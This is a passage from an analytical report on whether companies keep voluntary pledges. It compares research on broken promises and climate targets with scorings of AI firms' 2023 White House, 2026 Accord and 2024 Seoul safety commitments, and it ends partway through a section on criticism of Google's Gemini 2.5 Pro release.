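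Most AI pledges are promises to refrain from something, so they resemble a president's promise to stay out of a war more than a threat. People also punish a president who makes that promise and then joins the war. New information again softens the punishment, but by less than when a president abandons a threat. If a company starts selling to the military after promising not to, its explanation may therefore help less than the experiments on empty threats would suggest.

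Still, the results weaken the case for relying on audiences to enforce pledges about a technology that changes every few months. But the surveys probably exaggerate how well excuses work, because nobody in them disputes the president's story. At a real company, former employees may remember the meeting where managers made the decision and say that the stated reason played no part in it.

### Customers and workers

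In *Corporate Hypocrisy*, Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) showed consumers a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it, and varied which came first. Consumers thought the company more hypocritical when the statement came first. Because the conduct was equally bad in both versions, this is the closest thing in the consumer research to a pure audience cost. Making a promise could even leave the company worse off than saying nothing.

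Their further experiments looked at how a company can protect itself. How hypocritical the company seemed depended partly on how abstract its statement was. Warning people in advance that the company may sometimes fall short, which the researchers called inoculation, made it seem less hypocritical whether the statement was abstract or concrete. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy contained something similar in its notice of future "course corrections", although a policy on a new subject would also need such a notice for honest reasons. The experiments measured beliefs and attitudes, so they don't show how many of the annoyed consumers would have changed supplier.

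Evidence on workers is less direct. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) hired people through online labour marketplaces and told some of them about the employer's social responsibility. Those workers were willing to accept lower pay. This suggests that an employer would have to pay more after losing its good name, but the experiment didn't test a loss, and people may react differently to an employer that has lost a good reputation than to one that never had one. The jobs were also short and the workers easy to replace, almost the opposite of the situation at a leading AI laboratory.

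No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how people react when an AI company breaks a promise. Such an experiment would not be hard to run on the public, but it would be much harder to run on the researchers whose resignations would hurt a company most, since there are few of them and many would recognise the company in the scenario.

### What became of 1,041 climate targets

Companies' promises to cut their greenhouse gas emissions resemble AI pledges. Firms make them voluntarily and with some publicity, usually years before they have to deliver. Unlike most AI pledges, they include a number and a date, so an outsider can check what happened.

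In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They took the targets from CDP, which collects companies' climate disclosures. Each target ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of either the company's direct emissions or those from the energy it buys. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Together the companies emitted 2.5 billion tons directly in 2020, about 5% of the annual world total.

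The researchers counted a target as met if the company reported reaching it, and as missed if the company reported a final result that fell short. They counted a target as "disappeared" if the company stopped mentioning it before reporting a final result but still sent other information to CDP.

| What happened to the target | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received press coverage of the outcome |
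|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

The 61% success rate is respectable for promises that few people were checking. Easy targets or costs that were falling anyway may explain some of it. The results come from the companies' own reports, but the researchers checked them against actual emissions and found that companies that missed their targets had cut less.

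More than three times as many companies let a target disappear as openly missed one. The theory predicts this when few people are watching. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair, Finland's national airline. When 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements omitted its target for that year. The airline had meanwhile set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

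Jiang and colleagues think the companies whose emissions targets disappeared include some that dropped a target they expected to miss and others that replaced it with a more ambitious one. On average, these companies cut their emissions about as much as those that met their targets. But they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years, and of the abandoned targets for total emissions whose results the researchers could work out, 63% would have been missed. Covid is a poor explanation for most of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

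Counting only open failures would be misleading. In the energy industry, for example, only two companies missed their targets, but about 39% of targets disappeared.

### Almost nobody noticed

Reporters covered the missed targets of only three of the 88 companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies, and only 26 acknowledged missing the target. Of those, 16 did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". Reporters covered none of the failures that companies kept to themselves, and none of the 320 targets that disappeared.

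If press coverage is a fair measure of the chance that the public notices, that chance was about 3%. The invented company in the earlier inequality would gain 10 by breaking its pledge. At a 3% chance of notice, even if the public were certain to act, it would have to inflict a loss of nearly 300 to give the company a reason to keep the pledge. Investors and ratings agencies don't depend on newspapers and could have read the CDP data themselves, so their chance of noticing should have been higher.

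Investors, the media and ratings agencies reacted no more than the public did. The researchers looked at share prices over the three days around the release of the CDP data, the companies' own reports and any news stories. They also compared companies that missed their targets with those that met them, before and after, on shareholder proposals, the tone of environmental coverage and ratings agencies' environmental scores. None of these measures showed a statistically significant penalty.

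The researchers tested four innocent explanations for this. Investors might have reacted earlier, when companies reported that they were falling behind. They might have forgiven companies that had set unusually ambitious targets or been hit by the pandemic, or they might not have cared about emissions in industries that emit little. None of these explained the result. The one exception was that MSCI, a ratings agency, gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

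The results weren't significant, but with only 88 failures the analysis could have missed a modest penalty among the other things that move a share price. It also had no data on resignations, recruiting or sales, so it can't show how staff or customers reacted, and they are the two audiences that matter most in the AI cases. And because so few people heard about the failures, it can't show whether a well-informed public would have punished them. The experiments and the climate records are therefore compatible, since people may well dislike broken promises but impose no penalty for the ones they never hear about.

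The three publicised failures offer a small hint of how publicity affects companies. In the days around the articles, shares in Kraft Heinz returned 5.8% less than expected and those in FedEx 4.2% less, and both companies received shareholder proposals on the environment the following year. Two companies prove very little, particularly over a period long enough for other news to move the shares. If the effect is real, it unfortunately hurt only companies that had admitted their failures.

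### Rewards for promising

Companies benefited from announcing a target and did not lose those benefits if they missed it, which Jiang and colleagues describe as an opportunity for a "free lunch". The researchers found that long-term media sentiment about the companies and their environmental scores improved after the announcements, although share prices didn't move noticeably. The press covered the announcements of 89 companies and the outcomes of 51.

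Companies seem to have learned that nobody checks their targets. Those that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which the researchers consider consistent with this explanation. The same pattern could also appear if targets became fashionable and spread from the keenest companies to everyone else. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and that many of those targets are at risk.

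This qualifies Fearon's argument about signals. When companies are rewarded on the day they announce a pledge and face no penalty later, insincere companies have as much reason to promise as sincere ones.

### More scrutiny, and more disappearances

Press attention seems to help. Companies whose emissions received more press coverage met their targets more often and let fewer disappear, and both misses and disappearances were rarer in countries with a freer press. These correlations fit the theory, but they don't establish that attention was the cause, and a company that expects to meet its targets may seek coverage.

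Jiang and colleagues found that companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing met their targets less often, because more of the targets disappeared. They suggest that companies under legal pressure find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it in public, or that companies elsewhere report success more generously. If the first explanation is right, stronger enforcement of a pledge can lead companies to withdraw it unless the audience also punishes withdrawal.

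The remedies they propose mostly aim to make breaches visible. They support a proposed US rule that would require companies to disclose their targets and report progress every year. They also suggest fixed announcement dates, like those for company earnings, so that journalists know when to look, and organisations that track targets, especially those that vanish. Animal-welfare campaigners already keep such lists for companies' promises to buy only cage-free eggs, recording each company and its deadline. A grocer that stops mentioning its egg pledge can expect campaigners to ask why, scrutiny that Finnair had no reason to expect in 2020.

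### Joint promises without penalties

The chemical industry made a collective pledge a generation before the White House and Seoul commitments. Its American trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members promised to follow shared codes of environmental and safety practice.

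King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution records of members and non-members of the chemical industry's self-regulation programme over several years. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox attributed this to the lack of explicit sanctions. A company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and leave the expensive work to others. This is Olson's free-rider problem, applied to firms instead of citizens.

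The comparison has weaknesses. Companies chose whether to join, and those with the worst records may have had the most to gain from looking respectable. The programme may also have led non-members to improve, if customers came to expect its standards from everyone, in which case the comparison would understate its effect. Still, the results show that a company that signed is not necessarily behaving better than its competitors.

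### When protest moves share prices

King and Soule (2007), in *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs*, examined protests against American corporations between 1962 and 1990. They measured abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return around the day of a protest and the return expected given the rest of the market. Protests lowered share prices more when they concerned workers or consumers, groups on whom a company depends, and when they received more press coverage. The effect was smaller for companies that the press had already covered heavily, probably because investors had plenty of other information about them.

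So outsiders with no formal power over a company can cost its shareholders money, at least when the issue affects people the company needs. This supports the idea that outsiders have leverage, but most of the protesters in the study were not accusing a company of breaking a promise, and a fall in the share price doesn't show that the company changed its behaviour. Historical data on protests also usually comes from press reports, so it tends to miss protests that got no coverage, which presumably did companies the least harm.

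### How far this applies to AI companies

The largest difference is in attention. Reporters had over a thousand companies' climate targets to follow and little reason to choose any one of them. There are perhaps half a dozen leading AI companies, and when one signs a military contract or rewrites a safety policy, somebody usually writes about it within days. A 3% chance of being noticed is far too low for events like these. It may be about right for promises that outsiders can't easily see being kept or broken, such as how much computing power a safety team receives or how thoroughly a company tests a model. None of the climate research measures how often insiders reveal such things.

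The best reason to expect stronger enforcement in AI is that AI laboratories depend on researchers who are hard to replace. A food company that misses a climate target is unlikely to lose its factory workers as a result. No study described here covers a workforce as hard to replace as AI researchers. King and Soule found that protests hurt a company more when they concern groups it depends on. This is encouraging, but they measured the harm in share prices, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when it made its pledges.

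AI companies can more easily justify changing their pledges because their products change quickly. A ton of carbon dioxide was the same in 2020 as in 2010, so a company had no technical excuse for redefining its emissions target. But a safety test written in 2023 may be useless for a model released in 2026, and a sensible company would replace it. An audience then has to decide whether the new test is an improvement or a retreat, and Levendusky and Horowitz's respondents were inclined to accept an explanation. Most AI pledges also lack a deadline like the 2020 one for emissions targets, when anyone interested could have checked whether companies had met them.

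The climate and chemical records also include no customer that wanted a pledge broken, as the Pentagon did. Airlines and food companies let their targets lapse without anybody pushing them. When a customer does push an AI company to break a pledge, enforcement may be even weaker than in these records, at least where staff are unwilling to push back.

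## Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The White House commitments received more scrutiny than companies' climate targets for 2020, whose results hardly anyone checked. Journalists followed up on the commitments after a year, and four researchers later scored all 16 companies that had signed. The researchers' evidence ends on 31 December 2024, less than three weeks before the administration that had asked for the commitments left office.

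### What the companies promised

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. Apple joined in July 2024.

Two of the eight commitments concern safety before release. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means having testers try to make them misbehave, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. Two more concern security. The companies promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four, which fall under public trust, are to mark AI-made sound and images, publish what a model can and can't do, research harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

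The promises covered less than the announcement suggested. The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it did not cover a new model slightly weaker than the best from a rival company. The September version applied instead to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

The commitments contained no penalty for a company that ignored them, so the administration relied mainly on its threat to regulate. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) also announced forthcoming guidance on how federal agencies buy and use AI. This gave the administration some influence over companies that sell to the government, although it did not make the commitments a condition of sale. The companies said they intended to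 keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect, which gave them a reason to behave well while they expected such regulations and hoped to influence them.

### How the researchers scored the companies

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored companies on the eight commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the original wording. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the tests cover all the risks the White House listed.

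A company received a point only if its own public documents showed that it satisfied the indicator. The researchers excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because companies could then control their scores by deciding what to publish. They searched for documents by hand and used an AI search service to find others. A zero could mean that the company had done nothing, that it had published too little, or that the researchers had missed the right document.

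Two of the four researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and all four discussed the other 117. That is modest agreement for yes-or-no questions, since two people guessing at random would agree on about half. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording. For example, one indicator is whether a company takes steps to "protect children", which could mean filtering abusive images or limiting young children's use of a chatbot.

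OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The published abstract gives the average as 52%, while other versions of the paper give 53% or 54%.

| When they signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Adobe 37%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
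| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The September scores in the table average 43%, not 45%, because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir and Scale AI. The gap between the first two groups is large either way.

### Why the first signatories scored higher

Apple had only five months between signing and the end of the scoring period. Time explains much less of the difference between the July and September 2023 groups, because both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July group's business better. For instance, companies that mostly don't develop models signed the same commitment to protect model weights.

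Inflection's score supports this explanation. It signed in July 2023 with the leading companies but scored 37%, the same as four companies in the September group. Without Inflection, the first group's average rises to 74%. The other six companies in that group were the only signatories in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical advice on AI safety, and they all scored higher than the ten non-members. Most of the six are large companies that have staff to write safety documents and get a lot of press attention, so we can't tell from the scores whether attention, money or the association's advice made the difference.

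If signing early had itself made companies more careful, perhaps because the White House had chosen them first and watched them more closely, Inflection should have scored higher. Its result is evidence, though weak because it is only one company, that an invitation from the president is not enough to make a company more careful.

### Whether companies kept the promises that outsiders could see

The theory predicts that companies will do more to keep promises when an audience can notice a breach. The commitments offer a rough test because they differ greatly in how much an outsider can see. The last column of this table is a judgement, not part of the study.

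| Commitment | Average score | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and images | 92% | A good deal, by examining the material |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | Whether a report exists and what it covers |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Published research, but not how much authority safety teams have |
| Share information on risks | 53% | Membership of a forum, but not what members share |
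| Red-team models | 35% | Only what the company publishes |
| Address society's greatest challenges | 35% | Most projects, since companies like to advertise them |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Almost everything, since a reward must be public to work |
| Protect model weights | 17% | Very little |

The top and bottom of the table fit the prediction, but the 92% is misleading because companies that made no sound or image models received full credit for marking such material, which was worth four of the 30 points. The eight companies that did make such models averaged about 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of these companies follow a shared industry standard for labelling content.

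A company that wants outsiders to report flaws has good reason to advertise a reward for doing so, and anyone can check whether it has. Yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this commitment. A visible shortfall doesn't hurt a company unless somebody puts pressure on it, and few customers choose a supplier for its bug bounties.

The detailed scores for public reporting suggest another explanation, which is that companies kept the visible promises that served them anyway. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives all 16 companies the point for describing what their models can do, and all but Apple the point for listing prohibited uses. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received the point for publishing safety evaluations. All three kinds of document are equally visible, but a description of a model's abilities helps sell it and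 a list of prohibited uses helps shift blame to the customer, while a safety evaluation may contain bad news.

Companies also earned points more easily for joining a group than for taking action. Every company received a point for taking part in a forum on safety practices, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested AI models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the institute test their models. They were also the only companies whose published tests covered every risk on the White House's list.

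Companies scored worst on securing model weights. Eleven received no points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two of three possible points. (One table in the full paper gives Palantir all three, which would raise the average to 23%, but the text includes it among the eleven.) The low scores may reflect poor security or only a lack of disclosure, since a company that protects its weights well has some reason to keep the details from thieves. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company disclosed each practice, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk.

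A more basic problem with the test is that the scores count only what companies disclose, so a promise that outsiders can't observe will score badly even if every company keeps it. A link between visibility and high scores would therefore appear whether or not companies respond to being watched. The bug bounties and the safety evaluations are more useful than the overall ranking because both are easy to observe and companies still did badly on them.

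### Good paperwork and poor conduct

OpenAI scored highest, but two news reports, neither of which could affect its score, show how far disclosure and conduct can differ. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. In July 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o through in a single week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI also received the point for advancing AI safety research, although Fortune's sources had said months earlier that its team for controlling highly capable AI never received the promised computing power.

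The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child abuse there. A company with a large communications department could score well under these rules without changing much.

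In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent critic who tracked AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most commitments but often implementing them weakly. The bounty programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. He thought even a programme with this exclusion arguably complied, because the commitment was so loosely worded. Wang and colleagues' average of 52% looks harsher partly because they required proof of compliance, while he asked whether a company had clearly failed.

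The study also can't show that the commitments caused any of the good behaviour it found. It contains no companies that declined to sign and no scores from before July 2023, although some signatories were already red-teaming their models by then. Nine of the 16 companies had also signed the Seoul commitments by the time of scoring, so a practice adopted in late 2024 could have been a response to either document, or to neither. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to keep a promise within six months of making it, so that readers can tell whether they changed anything. Anthropic came closest to doing this, with a web page that matched each of its commitments to its actions.

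A better study would also have scored a few similar companies that never signed the commitments, and would have asked current and former employees about the practices the documents describe. Both steps would have taken more work, but without them OpenAI's score of 83% mainly shows that it had published suitable documents.

### When the administration changed

After President Trump replaced President Biden on 20 January 2025, his administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed some mandatory requirements. On 23 January, Trump signed his own order, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which the House Science Committee (2026) cites along with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The voluntary commitments remained in force, but the officials who had promised to remind companies about them were no longer in office.

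This is close to the case in the theory where the audience changes but the pledge doesn't. The White House could still embarrass companies, buy their products and propose laws, but its new occupants had not asked for these promises and had little reason to spend effort on them. In the earlier inequality, the chance that it would notice a breach and the chance that it would then act should both have fallen.

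The scores end too early to confirm this, but they would make a good baseline. The researchers released their search scripts, their sources and a reason for each score, so another team could apply the same 30 indicators to later documents. Without such a comparison, the effect of the change of government on the commitments is unmeasured.

Even a second round of scores would need careful interpretation, because competition and the companies' finances also changed after 2024. Comparing changes across the eight commitments would help separate these causes. If companies were responding to the new administration, they would likely have cut back most on work it cared little about, while protecting model weights at least as well as before. If they were short of time or money, they would likely have done worse on all eight commitments.

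Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rough substitute. It rates AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they publish about a model's data and computing power, the model itself and its use. Klyman and Bommasani also work on the index, and their method for the White House study borrows from it. Ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in the first edition, in October 2023. The average was 58 for fourteen developers in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in late 2025.

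The index changed between editions, so the change of administration does not fully explain the rise and fall in scores, though the timing matches closely. For the first edition, the researchers collected public information themselves. For the second, they asked companies to report on each indicator, and the average company disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100. These new disclosures account for most of the increase. The 2025 edition revised the indicators, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Some of the fall comes from these harder questions and different companies. The index also covers training data, which the White House commitments never mentioned.

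The 2024 edition is more useful than the decline for understanding enforcement. Companies published much more when a group of academics with no formal power asked for specific facts and said it would publish the scores. Such mild pressure may have worked because much of the missing information seems to have been easy to disclose. The same pressure would probably not have persuaded companies to delay a product.

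### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Trump administration's own set of promises, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. All except xAI had signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Palantir, which had also signed in 2023, had executives at the meeting but did not sign the accord.

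The Accord asks each company for four layers of control. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator must each check that these controls work. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

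These terms are narrower than the 2023 commitments, leaving out bias, privacy, content labels and public reports. But they are more concrete, and it is much easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has "empowered" its safety team.

The Accord is no more enforceable than its predecessor. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Hindustan Times reports, "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal force. Its text allows for lawmakers to adopt the measures later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with Trump's June order for a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine advanced models before release. The law firm thinks the Accord moved in the opposite direction, towards what the president described as "self-policing".

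The Accord lets each company pick its own auditor and sets no common method of testing, which is an obvious weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this type of arrangement a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but her concern is reasonable because an auditor that wants to be rehired has a motive to be lenient.

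### What the new audience wants

In October 2026 Trump created an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, it is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It will consult groups including consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

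The task force seems to want some of the promises kept. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, it set up a working group on the Accord at its first meeting, on 15 October. One of its leaders, Emil Michael of the Defense Department, is to develop ways for AI laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton said the government would deal with wrongdoing through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, or the Justice Department. The FTC's chairman helps to lead the task force, so this threat is more credible than a reminder from the White House. But it isn't clear that either agency would treat a broken promise under the Accord as wrongdoing if the company had broken no law.

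The same officials worry about slowing the industry down. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group must advise the president within 120 days on the risks of AI and the consequences of excessive regulation. The group's charter proposes studying whether laboratories should be legally required to report security failures. Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue. Two Democratic members of Congress questioned whether the group would produce lasting or concrete protections.

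A company would therefore have reason to fear this audience if it hid a serious hack, but probably little reason if it stopped studying bias or published less about its models. Delaying a model for safety reasons might please some officials and annoy others. The administration had already punished Anthropic for keeping limits on military use, so the companies know that its approval depends on more than keeping promises.

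The most useful follow-up so far came on 3 December 2026, when officials met representatives of the six signatories and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance.

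The 2023 commitments had no such dates. On 1 January, journalists will be able to ask each company whether it has an auditor and who that is. But none of the milestones that CNA reports requires a company to publish the auditor's findings. A company could meet every deadline and receive a damning report without its customers or most of its staff ever hearing of it.

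## Scoring the 2024 Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments have no more legal force than the White House commitments, but they came with a deadline. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 organisations each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. A safety framework describes which severe risks a company tests its models for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anyone could check whether a company had published one on time, but it was much harder to judge whether the framework was any good and whether the company followed it.

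### What the companies promised

Ten of the 16 original signatories were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, from China. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax joined later.

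According to the text the UK and Republic of Korea governments published, each company would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable unless the company reduces them. It would also explain how it chose the thresholds and what it would do if a model reached one. If a company could not bring the risks below its thresholds, it committed "not to develop or deploy" the model at all. Keeping that last promise might mean giving up an entire model, a much larger sacrifice than anything the White House had asked for.

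The companies kept a lot of discretion. Each would choose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and would decide for itself whether a model had reached them. Companies could withhold commercially sensitive details. The text says it should be possible to assess whether a company's thresholds have been breached, but it doesn't assign anyone to do so.

At the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, the UK government announced. The later French summit ended without any such thresholds, so outsiders could compare a company's conduct only with its own rules.

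### Who published a framework

METR (formerly ARC Evals), which advised Anthropic on its 2023 policy, keeps a list of safety frameworks. It has a stake in the idea because it originally proposed such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories without one.

| What the company had published | Signatories |
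|---|---|
| A framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| A framework between the Seoul summit and about the deadline | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver |
| A draft at the deadline and a full version six months later | xAI |
| A framework that METR added to its list later | Nvidia |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of how it governs AI), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
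| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI risked little by promising a framework, because they already had one. Of the other 13 original signatories, seven have published a framework and six have not.

The deadline probably made a difference. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the week before the French summit or as it opened, and xAI released its draft on the opening day, 10 February 2025. Some of them may have been planning a framework anyway, but they would be unlikely to have all finished in the same week without the deadline. Their executives were also about to meet ministers and journalists in Paris, where a company without a framework could expect awkward questions.

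That threat did not work on every company. Mistral, France's leading AI company, missed a deadline set for a summit in Paris. A company's home country doesn't explain much either, since G42 published a framework and the Technology Innovation Institute, also from the United Arab Emirates, did not.

The promise to publish a framework made no exception for companies without "frontier" models, but some companies may have thought it hardly applied to them. The commitments cover only frontier models, those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a company whose models lag behind could argue that it has none.

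### What the frameworks contain

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, graded the original 16 signatories from A to F in a tracker. The grades give its opinion of how good each written policy was and, where there was evidence, how well the company had carried it out. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. Six companies received an F, and METR lists the same number of original signatories without a framework for severe risks.

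Meta and xAI were among the ten even though both had published something, so METR's count of documents makes the companies look better than the tracker does. The tracker also found that the risk thresholds were vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

In METR's comparison of the 12 frameworks, nine set out conditions for stopping the deployment of a model, and eight set out conditions for stopping its development. The central and most demanding Seoul promise covers both, but only the frameworks from Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did. So in December 2025, six of the 20 signatories had a published policy that even addressed the whole promise.

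Those policies were also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say. Several measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. Meta promised to protect a dangerous model from theft only as far as was "commercially practicable", which excuses it whenever protection would cost too much.

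OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how a company can use unclear wording. OpenAI classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were meant only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to measure. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, which campaigns on such cases. Two outside critics she cites did not find the wording ambiguous, but no independent body could settle the question before the release.

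### Two years later

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, grades leading companies twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The experts chose how to weight the indicators in each area, and the overall grade is the average of the area scores. The institute relies largely on public documents and companies' survey answers, which it can't verify.

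The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes an indicator for the Seoul commitments, which seven of the nine companies it assesses had signed. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks, while Mistral and Z.ai still had not 16 months after the deadline. Anthropic and Meta claimed to have put most of their frameworks into practice, and the index describes implementation at Google, OpenAI and xAI as still in progress.

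The signatories can be compared with two companies that never signed, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which was not possible with the White House scores. For safety frameworks, the panel gave Alibaba a D- and DeepSeek an F. Z.ai and Mistral, which had signed, received the same two grades. Signing seems to have made no difference to the companies that then ignored the deadline. However, four companies are too few to prove much, and the institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to China's regulations. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models for others to modify, even though their customers can build in the safety controls they need.

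The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It isn't clear whether such changes break the Seoul commitments, because signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and this applies even to the paragraph about withholding dangerous models. A company can therefore say that it has changed its approach and kept its promise, although a promise not to release a dangerous model restricts a company very little if it may release one whenever a competitor does.

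### Parliamentarians against Google

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model, without a report on its safety tests. Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics considered this a breach of the White House and Seoul commitments. Google had already made the model available to all free users when its head of product for Gemini said the company had tested it but considered the release "experimental".

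A short report followed on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google expanded it to 17 pages on 28 April. The expanded version mentioned outside testers but didn't name them. A longer technical report came in June.

On 29 August, 60 British MPs and peers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of violating the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), the signatories wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name outside testers and say when they did their work.

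PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google's late report violated the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. It also says Google explicitly broke its promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in those assessments, because the company would not tell reporters whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

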